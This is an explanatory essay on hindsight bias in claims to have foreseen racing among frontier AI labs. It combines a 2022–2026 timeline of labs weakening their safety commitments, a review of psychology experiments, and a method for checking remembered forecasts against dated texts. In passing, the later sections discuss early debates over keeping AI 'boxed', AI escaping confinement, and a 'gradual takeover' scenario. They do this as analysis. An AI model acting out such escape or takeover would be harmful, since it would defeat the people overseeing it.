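# Hindsight bias in claims to have foreseen the race between AI labs

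## What does it mean to say that racing between AI labs was "always expected"?

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone online could use for free. Google released a competing product within four months. Over the next three years, the frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) rushed products to market, sought very large sums of money and in some cases loosened their own safety rules. Journalists, officials and the labs' own staff came to call this a race.

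Some people who had worried about AI for years said they had always expected AI labs to race. The opposite claim is that nobody saw it coming. Both are retrospective claims, meaning statements made after an event about what a person or group had expected beforehand. They are hard to take at face value, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was or how strongly they predicted it. But the claims first need clarifying, because "race" and "expected" can each mean several things, and a speaker can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

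### What counts as racing

AI developers are racing when they speed up capability work or releases, or cut safety work, because a rival may get ahead. Showing that they are racing therefore requires evidence of their motive as well as their conduct. A company that shortens its safety tests because it has automated them is not racing, and neither is one that releases a product early because the product is ready.

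The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* defines a race differently, as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced AI first, in which the winner takes all or most of the benefits. *AI Racing* (2024), an entry on LessWrong, a forum that has long debated AI risk, defines it as a situation in which each actor has an incentive to advance capabilities even if everyone would be better off if none did.

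In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) objects to treating the labs' conduct and their incentives as the same thing. She imagines chess champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. They are playing chess, but it is not a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, many companies may be building AI as fast as they can even though speed is not in their interest. So a person who predicted years ago that labs would race because the winner takes everything made two claims, one about behaviour and one about payoffs. Hurried releases after 2022 support the claim about behaviour but do not settle whether the winner takes everything.

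Labs that are racing may release models faster, spend more, do less safety testing, or withdraw or soften public promises about what they will refuse to do. Each of these needs a separate forecast, because someone could easily have foreseen heavy spending, which is common in new industries, without foreseeing that a company would take back a promise to stop.

### What the labs did, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: About four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Google's Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to lead the way in giving the public such tools without controls. Fortune (2023) set that interview beside OpenAI's release.
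- December 2022: ChatGPT passed a million users within days, according to Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*. By 22 December SiliconANGLE (2022) was relaying a New York Times report of a "code red" at Google, where chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended dozens of meetings to prepare a response.
- January 2023: Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its review of AI products and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take in releasing them, as Fast Company Middle East recounted. Staff at Meta circulated memos asking for quicker approvals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cited six current and former employees of the two companies on the pressure to move faster.
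- February and March 2023: Google hurried to announce its chatbot Bard one day before Microsoft could announce its own, according to Fast Company Middle East. Bard opened in March, the month in which OpenAI brought out its GPT-4 model. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calls the competition "a race to the bottom".
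- September 2023: Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI employees had founded, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.
- April 2025: OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) passed on. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had been able to spend six months on GPT-4. In the same month OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported.
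- December 2025: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own, this time over Google's Gemini models. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI could not afford to slow down and was counting on raising a further $100 billion.
- February 2026: Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

There is good evidence that competition motivated Google in the winter of 2022–23, when the company changed its review procedures within weeks of a rival's release and insiders described the pressure. The evidence is weaker for the shorter tests at OpenAI. Press accounts attribute them to competition, but when a reporter asked about them, a company spokesperson pointed to the updated framework and defended its safety practices, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

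Anthropic's decision is the hardest to classify. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That meets the definition of racing above, or comes very close. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he was mainly correcting design flaws and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. But he also wrote that it is not good to get responsible companies to slow down when others will not, which is again a reason based on what competitors do.

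The old promise was already conditional, because the previous version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that clause in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but still sees a large change. He reads the new version as turning an exception for emergencies into a standing rule that Anthropic will hold back only if its rivals have explicitly agreed to do the same.

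By September 2026, people could use the word "race" without having to defend it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruling out a pause because China would not pause. Two days later, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

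### Who says they expected it

Few explicit statements of "I expected this" have a name and a date attached. The clearest ones are mostly about one event, Anthropic's decision of February 2026, and Mowshowitz collected several of them in his post of 1 April 2026.

Ruben Bloom, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. He now felt a bitter "I told you so", because he had predicted years earlier that "competitive pressures would erode any and perhaps all commitments". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, wrote that he had never given any credence to Anthropic's policy. He asked readers to update their beliefs and "not always be surprised in the same direction". In a reply to Karnofsky, I.M.J. McInnis called it "completely obvious from day one" that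 incentives would force Anthropic to abandon safety measures, and described the weakening of the policy as "priced in".

All of these concern weakened commitments, rather than release dates, budgets or the length of safety tests. Bloom's comes closest to a claim about racing itself, because he names competition as the cause. Yudkowsky's is compatible with other causes, since drafters who face no competition can still write a policy so loosely that it is empty.

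Others close to the events reported the reverse. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said of the prospects for policy and coordination, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this ..." Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought he might have predicted Anthropic and OpenAI better if he had assumed that their staff would rationalise more and be more willing to take risks.

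### Five strengths of the claim

"We expected it" can rest on anything from a passing remark to a changed career. It helps to separate five cases.

- Racing was mentioned as possible. Somebody wrote that it might happen. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked in its introduction to scaling policies what would follow if the companies that adopted them slowed down while others rushed ahead. Karnofsky reproduces the passage. It proves that METR's staff had thought of the problem, but it gives no hint of how likely they considered it.
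- Racing was analysed. Somebody worked out what would follow if labs raced. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from 2026 and so no evidence of foresight, has the typical form. It posits two competing labs, each with private evidence of danger, and derives a trap in which both set the threshold for action too high for fear of losing their position. This is a conditional model. Its author needs no opinion on whether a race will occur.
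- Racing was called likely. Somebody wrote "probably" or "I expect", without a number or a date. Bloom's prediction, as he remembers it, belongs here.
- Racing was given a probability or described in detail. An invented example would be a 70 per cent chance that, before the end of 2025, at least one of the three leading labs halves its testing time and its staff cite a rival as the reason. A forecast like this can fail, and a reader can tell when it has.
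- Racing was acted on. Somebody turned down a job, moved money or drafted a company's rules on the assumption that it would happen.

The items on the list do not always build on one another. A person may act on a 10 per cent chance of a race because the stakes are so high, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. A decision that involves sacrifice shows that someone took the possibility seriously, but does not by itself show that they thought it probable.

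People sometimes use evidence for a weak version of the claim to support a strong one. Suppose a speaker says, "Competitive pressure was on our list of risks back in 2015, so when the labs cut their testing time in 2025 it went exactly as we had said it would." The risk may have been on the list, but the speaker is also claiming a detailed forecast, with a form of racing and a rough date. The list entry isn't evidence of that forecast, yet a listener who finds it there may think the whole sentence confirmed.

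A speaker can also make the opposite mistake. Few people gave a numerical forecast of racing before 2022, and a speaker may conclude from this that nobody saw it coming, even though some people had mentioned or analysed it.

### Whose expectation?

One comment in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post describes the weakening of Anthropic's commitments as something that "was expected to happen", without specifying who expected it. This may mean that the commenter expected it, that the group expected it, or that it could have been expected.

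A claim about one person depends on what that person thought, wrote or told others at the time. When Yudkowsky's remark reached LessWrong, a reader asked where he had called the policy empty in advance, and searched but found nothing. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post then remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions aloud to about thirty people at a gathering in 2024. The first reader replied that people may describe their own past beliefs as they like, and that it is courteous to accept the description, but that someone who asks to be trusted as a forecaster needs more, preferably a clear written prediction. Karnofsky made a weaker claim about himself in the same debate, since it described only what he would have said. He wrote that if anyone had asked him at the start, he would have said that he expected fundamental changes to the policy.

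A claim about what a group expected needs evidence about its members, including those who expected something else. People around LessWrong and Anthropic had different expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. The LessWrong user aysja doubted that most people would have predicted the removal of the pause commitment. A few correct early predictions cannot establish what "we" expected, especially since the people who were right have more reason to speak up afterwards.

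Whether racing could have been expected depends on the evidence at the time, not on whether anyone expected it. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this kind of claim when he called it "extremely foreseeable" that Anthropic would be unable to keep its promises. Testing his claim would require examining what information was available in 2023 and how strongly it favored that outcome over others. The outcome could have been foreseeable even if everyone missed the signs, and a correct prediction wouldn't prove that it was, since the prediction may have been a lucky guess.

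The answers matter because people who fully expected the labs' conduct, and had already counted it in their estimates of the danger from AI, have no reason to change those estimates when it occurs. People who did not expect it do have a reason, but they will leave their estimates unchanged if they wrongly remember having expected it.

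## How does knowing the outcome change what people remember expecting?

Psychologists have tested people's memories of what they expected since the 1970s. Some experimenters tell one group how an episode ended, tell another group nothing, and ask both how likely that ending was. Others collect forecasts before an event and later ask the same people to recall them. The second method is closer to the case of someone who says in 2026 that they always expected AI labs to race, since that is a claim about a past forecast, but the first explains more about how the distortion arises.

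### One war, four endings

Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiment in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage offered reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, against commanders used to fighting on plains. One group read only this passage. Four other groups each read it with a different outcome added at the end: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Three of these outcomes were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

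Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Those who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among students who read no ending. Fischhoff also ran the experiment with three other episodes. In all 24 comparisons, students who read an ending rated it more probable than those who did not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, though hardly any of them rated it as certain.

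The students also rated how much each statement in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. One statement was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who didn't know the outcome rated it 4.28. Remarks about competition between developers similarly stand out to anyone who rereads old writings on AI today, and it is easy to assume that they stood out to readers at the time.

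Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The average shift fell only to 9.2 points, a drop that chance could explain. When he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had seen no ending, the shift was 8.7 points. This bears on claims about what any careful observer could have seen in 2022, because making such a claim requires imagining a person who does not know what came next.

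Part of the shift might be reasonable, since an outcome is itself evidence about how likely it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue balls are drawn, the fifth is blue. It is then right to think that the chance of drawing blue was somewhat above 50 per cent. Similarly, a person who watched Google change its review procedures within weeks of ChatGPT's release may sensibly conclude that labs respond to rivals more strongly than it had seemed, but would be mistaken to remember having thought so in 2021.

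### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

An experimenter can catch that mistake only with a written record of the original forecast. Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff collected such forecasts in 1972, before US President Richard Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union. They asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. The students did not know they would be asked about their answers again. Two weeks to several months later, 119 of them tried to reproduce their original estimates, then marked which events they believed had happened.

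Students showed the bias for events they believed had happened if their remembered figures were too high more often than too low. Among those who had made their forecasts about two weeks earlier, 67 per cent showed it, compared with 84 per cent when several months had passed. The difference falls just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test. For events students believed had not happened, the bias was weaker, with 57 per cent showing it overall, and it did not grow with time.

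According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had given an outcome a 60 per cent chance typically remembered giving it about 76 per cent if they believed it had happened, and about 45 per cent if they believed it had not. For an original forecast of 20 per cent, the remembered figures were about 61 and 20 per cent. Ordinary forgetting cannot explain the difference, because it would push both memories of the same forecast in the same direction. The numbers are rough, since a few points on the lines are based on five or fewer answers.

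The students thus remembered fewer surprises than they had experienced. By their own account, ten per cent of the outcomes they had called impossible did happen. In their reconstructed forecasts, very few events given less than a 30 per cent chance came true.

Making a forecast did not seem to keep people from misremembering it. Some students had made no forecast and said afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers shifted in much the same way as the other students' memories.

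Of the classic experiments, this one is the closest to remembered forecasts about AI. But the students had given exact figures in answer to specific questions, and had no reputation to defend. Most people who say they expected a race gave no figure, have had years to forget, and have argued about AI in public ever since. These differences would probably make their memories less accurate than the students'.

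### "I said so", "it had to happen", "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews several decades of research and distinguishes three parts of the bias: a distorted memory of one's own forecast, a sense that the event was inevitable, and a sense that one could have foreseen it.

When people cannot recall a forecast they made, they reconstruct it from what they know now, which distorts it. Knowing the outcome makes memories that agree with it easier to recall than the rest. Someone who hears of a "code red" at Google remembers old conversations about competitive pressure more readily than those about how cautious Google was, and so remembers expecting more of a race than they did.

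An event comes to seem inevitable because people explain it. A coherent story makes its ending look like the only possible one, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose work Roese and Vohs draw on here, argued that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may lead to many results, but people looking back start from the one result that occurred and trace it to one or a few causes. "Companies compete, so the labs raced" is one such story, yet Google already had competitors in the weeks before ChatGPT appeared and was still holding back.

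People's belief that they could have foreseen an event depends partly on how easily an explanation comes to mind. In several experiments, people who had to think of two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of ten, because two reasons come easily and people mistake that ease for certainty.

Self-esteem also affects this belief, and the direction depends on a person's role. According to Roese and Vohs, bystanders tend to say they knew what would happen, which makes them look knowledgeable, while people who had some control over a bad result tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which spares them blame. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. If the pattern holds for AI, one would expect outside critics to say "I told you so" and lab employees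 to say they had misjudged their surroundings. Statements about Anthropic's February 2026 decision divide roughly this way. The critics may still have been right and the employees honestly surprised, but the pattern by itself is poor evidence of either.

People also tend to remember becoming certain earlier than they did. In an experiment by Florian Fessel and colleagues, described by Roese and Vohs, participants repeatedly estimated the chance of an outcome while they watched events unfold. Afterwards they recalled fairly accurately the order in which their confidence had grown, but placed each step earlier than it had occurred. The events lasted less than a minute, so it is a guess that the same happens over years. If it does, a person who became convinced of a race in February 2023, when Google hurried to announce Bard, might sincerely remember being convinced before ChatGPT came out.

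### How large is the effect?

Hindsight bias is modest when averaged over many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They also noticed that general-knowledge questions from almanacs can produce unusually large effects, so quiz results are a poor guide to memories of political or commercial events. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are similar.

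Recent attempts to repeat the classic experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, asked 890 people to judge as if they did not know the outcome, as Fischhoff had done, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is larger than the average. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. But an online atlas of replications lists two failures alongside the first result in its entry for Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded from a preregistered study that the original experiment replicates poorly, and Pinto (2024) found no significant difference. Both studies added questions about depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent of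 each other. They are a reason to doubt that this procedure works reliably, but they count for little against the dozens of studies behind the averages.

If people's estimates of an event typically lie about 25 percentage points from their average, an effect of 0.39 standard deviations is about ten points, close to what Fischhoff measured. A person who remembers giving a race between AI labs a 70 per cent chance may really have given it 60. But estimates vary a great deal between people. If one person who knows the outcome and one who does not are picked at random, the first will give the higher estimate about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 without any bias, assuming that estimates follow a bell curve.

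A ten-point shift would rarely make someone who had dismissed the idea of a race remember predicting one. The Nixon study is less reassuring, because the lowest forecasts shifted most. Large shifts also occur outside the laboratory. PsyBlog's *Hindsight Bias*, a popular summary of the research, reports that founders whose businesses later failed had estimated their chances of success at 77.3 per cent on average, but afterwards remembered estimating 58.8 per cent.

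There is less evidence on people who forecast world events for a living. A chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), first published in 1978, describes a small test on intelligence analysts. Its author had trouble finding analysts who had given numerical estimates of events whose outcome was clear. He asked those he found to recall their estimates, and says the results were not clear-cut but tended to agree with the experiments on students.

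### Can written accounts drift too?

Groups keep their past in documents as well as in memory, and documents might be more stable. Wikipedia is a good place to check this because it keeps earlier versions of its articles and requires editors to rely on published sources. For example, the Fukushima nuclear plant had an article before the March 2011 accident, so researchers can compare what editors wrote before and after it.

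A group of psychologists made such comparisons for Wikipedia articles on a wide range of events. Most articles showed no hindsight bias. The group's summary in the University of Münster's *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia* states that the bias was limited to articles about disasters. A later comparison, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress, 2020), favoured the encyclopedia over individuals.

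*I knew it all along*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that the hindsight bias in a text is related to its author's own bias, and that reading the text can increase the reader's. The Wikipedia researchers observed this increase even in people who already knew about the event. Histories of the AI race are probably more prone to hindsight bias than the average encyclopedia article, because blog posts and magazine features seldom have rules as strict as Wikipedia's and some of their authors regard the race as a disaster in the making. A person who was undecided in 2022, and has since read many accounts that trace the race back to the founding of OpenAI, may come to mistake that story for their own earlier opinion.

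Retellings also contain ordinary copying errors, which are another reason to go back to the original text. *Hindsight bias*, a page on LessWrong, wrongly credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, who ran the Nixon study. The CIA chapter reports that the students' bias grew with time both for events they believed had happened and for events they believed had not, but it grew only for the first kind.

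### What weakens or reverses the bias

Knowing about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which people learned about the bias and the earlier results, tried to compensate for it, and could not. So although many people in the AI debate know the concept well, they are still prone to the bias.

Explaining how things could have turned out differently does help reduce hindsight bias. In a study that Roese and Vohs report, physicians who gave a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less bias after they learned which was correct, though some bias remained. Somebody who remembers expecting an AI race could similarly imagine that Google had kept its chatbots in-house in 2023 for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, that interest in ChatGPT had faded, and that the large labs had agreed on a minimum testing period.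 They could then ask whether this would have astonished them, or whether they would now be explaining that big companies always protect their reputations. The CIA chapter recommends a similar question: "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?"

Imagining alternative outcomes can backfire. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three, because people who struggle to think of ten may conclude from the difficulty that nothing else could have happened. An alternative that depends on one satisfying cause can also make the bias worse. "If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, nobody would have raced" imagines a different outcome, but it also explains the race neatly, which makes the race look more predictable.

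Instructions can undo some of the hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants judge an outcome with hindsight and then judge it from the earlier point of view, and their estimates came back down. A written forecast is a better remedy, because its author can look it up instead of having to remember it. Writing down the reasons as well should make the forecast easier to recall, because people remember more accurately what they have thought through in detail.

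It is less clear whether expertise protects against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task was associated with a smaller bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used more data and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think the effect of expertise depends on feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Political experts get rarer and vaguer feedback, and Philip Tetlock found that they were skilled at explaining away failed forecasts. People who forecast the conduct of AI labs are in much the same position.

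When an outcome is very surprising, the bias can disappear or reverse. Surprise makes people look for an explanation, and if they find a good one, the outcome soon seems inevitable. Otherwise, they may continue to think nobody could have predicted it, and may even rate it as less foreseeable than they did beforehand. Competition between companies is such a familiar explanation that surprise at the labs' conduct may not have lasted long.

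People can judge an outcome less foreseeable after learning it and still remember their own expectations as closer to it than they were. In the experiment in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable once they knew it, but their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards it. So a person might sincerely say that nobody could have seen the AI race coming and still remember their own forecast as more accurate than it was.

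### A correct memory with an unfair verdict

Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) discusses an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later. The first court showed hindsight bias if it believed that the earthquake had been more predictable than it was. It would have shown outcome bias if it had accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake but condemned the group's advice simply because people died.

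The same distinction applies to AI. A critic may correctly remember thinking in 2023 that Anthropic's promise to pause had an even chance of surviving. If they now call everyone who joined the company that year a fool because the promise did not survive, their memory is accurate but their verdict depends on the outcome. A record of the old forecast can correct a faulty memory, but judging the decision to join also requires knowing what those people had reason to believe at the time.

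### From the average to a single claim

The experiments cannot show that a particular person is misremembering. Even in the Nixon study, a third of the students who answered after two weeks did not show the bias for events they believed had happened. Ruben Bloom may accurately remember predicting that competition would erode the labs' commitments.

Hindsight bias weakens a person's claim to have foreseen the race as evidence that they did. In an invented example, 30 of 100 people expected the labs to race, and 27 of those 30 now say so. If 5 per cent of the other 70 wrongly remember having expected it, there will be three or four false claims, and nearly nine claims in ten will be true. If 25 per cent misremember, there will be 17 or 18 false claims, and only about six in ten will be true. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely people who expected the race are to claim they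 did as people who did not, falls from 18 to 3.6. A listener should therefore give the claim much less weight, but it still makes it more likely that the speaker expected a race.

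## How can a claim of foresight be checked against dated records?

A text written before the event may settle whether Ruben Bloom or anyone else expected AI labs to race, if the checker does not choose passages, dates and readings to suit a conclusion. Working in a fixed order helps because the checker makes each choice before seeing the evidence that might tempt them to change it.

1. Restate the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
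2. Fix the cut-off date, after which nothing counts as foresight.
3. Collect everything the person wrote on the subject, including whatever does not fit.
4. Confirm when each text appeared and whether anyone changed it later.
5. Ask people who do not know the author what each passage predicts.
6. Look for passages that point the other way.
7. Compare the person with others who wrote at the same time.

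A LessWrong exchange from May 2024 is small enough to check with these steps. It concerned the commercial release of AI rather than racing itself, but one side said that nobody had foreseen a development and the other said that he always had.

### "No one" and "always"

In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024), Lukas Gloor listed developments that he felt he could have foreseen but had not. One concerned "boxing", or keeping a powerful AI cut off from the internet. In early discussions of AI risk, people spent a lot of time on whether such a system could escape. To Gloor's knowledge, nobody had highlighted the possibility that companies would gradually build more helpful AI tools, release them for profit and connect them to the internet. In that future, safety groups design tests, but governments struggle to make a failed test trigger a slowdown, and releasing new models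 remains the default.

Kaj Sotala, who had written about AI risk for years, replied that he "always had something like this" as one of his default scenarios. He cited a 2015 article and a 2018 book chapter, which he wrote had both discussed the financial incentive to deploy increasingly sophisticated narrow AI until it became artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. He conceded that his version lacked some key details, such as the culture of releasing models. He also distinctly remembered asking in a comment why anyone bothered with arguments about AI escaping when money would make its release inevitable. But he could not remember whether he had posted the comment on LessWrong, Facebook or Twitter, none of which has a good way to search old comments.

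Gloor qualifies his claim with "to my knowledge", so it is about his own reading and no document can refute it. A testable version is that nobody published a description of this future as a serious possibility before the cut-off date. A single earlier text would disprove that, so much depends on what "highlighted" means. Elsewhere in the post, Gloor says that to have highlighted today's kind of language model in advance, someone would have had to describe the scenario in enough detail to single it out and give it a non-trivial probability.

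The words "always", "something" and "default" make Sotala's claim vague. A testable version is that, before the cut-off date, he wrote about companies deploying AI for profit until it became general, and treated this as one of the main ways AI could develop.

The usual cut-off date of 30 November 2022 is lenient. Gloor thought it was a lot to ask for anyone to have foreseen the current kind of model before GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. A stricter cut-off would therefore be the end of 2018, and both texts that Sotala cited would still qualify.

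### Finding and dating the texts

The article is Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. Its date is secure because the journal, rather than the authors, recorded it. The journal received the manuscript in April 2014 and published it online that December. A correction in May 2015 changed only the reference list.

Sotala announced an earlier version of the article on his blog in July 2013, as the technical report *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013). The authors later revised the text, so a passage from the article counts as a record from 2013 only if the report contains it too. Even the abstract changed, from a "catastrophic risk to humanity" to "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale".

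Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, summarizes the book chapter. The date on a blog post is weaker evidence than a journal's, because the blog's owner can change the post later without leaving a trace. Sotala's LessWrong copy is dated 12 February 2018 and has comments from readers, which would make a later rewrite easier to notice. But the two copies are not independent evidence if one site imports its text from the other. A web archive capture is better evidence because it shows the exact wording on a known day.

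Collecting everything also turns up a blog post that Sotala did not cite in his reply. Sotala (2016), *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, published that April, describes ways an AI might come to act on its own. It might escape, or its makers or owners might release it for economic benefit or under competitive pressure. Sotala thought a company whose rivals let AI run their business would probably lose out unless it did the same. He expected this pressure to appear while AI was still narrow and to intensify as it became more general. He thought the risk of malfunction would hold back established companies and give startups an opening. He also pointed out that one careful group's success in confining its AI might achieve little if another group built one and released it.

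This comes close to the comment Sotala could not find, and makes it more believable that he wrote one. But he remembers making a stronger claim in the comment, that release was inevitable and made the whole question of escape irrelevant. In 2016 he concluded only that confinement was not sufficient. He may well have made the stronger claim, since people are often blunter in comments than in essays, or he may have come to remember a milder remark as stronger than it was after the labs released their models.

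### Readers who do not know the author or the outcome

The passage that best fits Gloor's scenario is an example in the 2018 summary that Sotala called "the gradual takeover". In it, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems. The systems are narrow at first, but upgrades make some of them general. People know this is risky, but by then they depend on the systems, which are profitable.

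A reader in 2026 will see similarities to the present in this, and one who admires Sotala may see more. Removing his name would remove the effect of admiration, but readers would still know what happened, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that asking them to ignore it would do little good.

Hiding which outcome is under test is more promising. The organiser could write short descriptions of four futures, mix Sotala's passage with passages by other authors, and ask ten people to match each passage to the future it fits best. If they guessed at random and independently, two or three would typically pick any given future for Sotala's passage, and eight or more would do so only about once in 2,400 trials. The four futures have to be similar, or the test is too easy. Raters would rule out a future in which a secret government project escapes from its laboratory, but they might match Sotala's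 gradual takeover to one in which businesses automate their own offices with specialised software and no company ever offers a general chatbot to the public. If raters split between that future and the real one, the passage does not single out what happened.

A language model trained only on text from before November 2022 seems well suited to rating old passages without hindsight, as long as no later information reaches it. It could also judge thousands of passages, and other people could repeat the test. But later information is hard to keep out. Most of GPT-4's initial training data ended in September 2021, but OpenAI acknowledged that a small amount was newer. Web pages can contain text added years after the date at the top. Developers often train a model further on examples written later, by people who know what happened. A web search can bring in recent articles, and a carelessly worded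 question can reveal the outcome, as in "Did this author foresee the race that ChatGPT set off?"

The organiser can detect some of this leakage by asking the model about unrelated events from after its cut-off date, and by asking it to rate the four futures before it sees any passage. If it already rates the real one much higher than the others, its training data may have included the outcome, though it may also just be a good forecaster. In either case, the relevant measure is how far the passage changes its ratings. Even if a model passes these checks, its training data may still have included later information that the questions did not cover.

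A model whose training data end in 2021 would still have some hindsight about a passage from 2014, even if no later text leaked into it, because its data include seven more years of events, such as GPT-3 and the large investments in AI. It may also recognise a well-known author's text with the name removed. Today's models that are best at interpreting text were all trained on data that include how things turned out. An early model's rating is therefore useful as a second opinion, especially where it differs from the human raters' judgments, but it should not decide a case by itself.

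Current models are better suited to finding old texts, where their knowledge of the outcome does less harm because a researcher can check whether a quoted passage exists. But a model asked to find predictions of a race will tend to return predictions of a race, so the researcher also needs to ask separately for passages that predicted something else.

### Passages that point the other way

In the introduction to their article, Sotala and Yampolskiy list confining an AGI and building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, among the proposals they consider most promising in the medium term. In 2024 Sotala recalled that the article had argued that both would be of limited value, because people have an incentive to deploy AI as soon as they develop it. He could have held both views if the other options looked worse. But someone who thought that commercial release had made confinement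 pointless would be unlikely to put it on a short list of promising ideas.

In 2016 Sotala noted that many AI systems were already connected to the internet, but he hoped that researchers would start adding safeguards once their systems seemed more general. In 2018 he described a gradual takeover as one of four example scenarios, and he gave no probability for any of them. He explained that he offered several because concentrating on one makes people miss the others, so it is hard to call any of the four his default.

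The best evidence for "default" is in the article, where Sotala and Yampolskiy open their case with two reasons to fear a catastrophe. One is that people will come to rely on AGIs that start as obedient tools and then make more and more of the decisions. The other is a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. Gradual dependence was already half of the argument in 2014. They also wrote that companies have a strong economic incentive to replace workers with more sophisticated AI, and that this could eventually lead to AGI.

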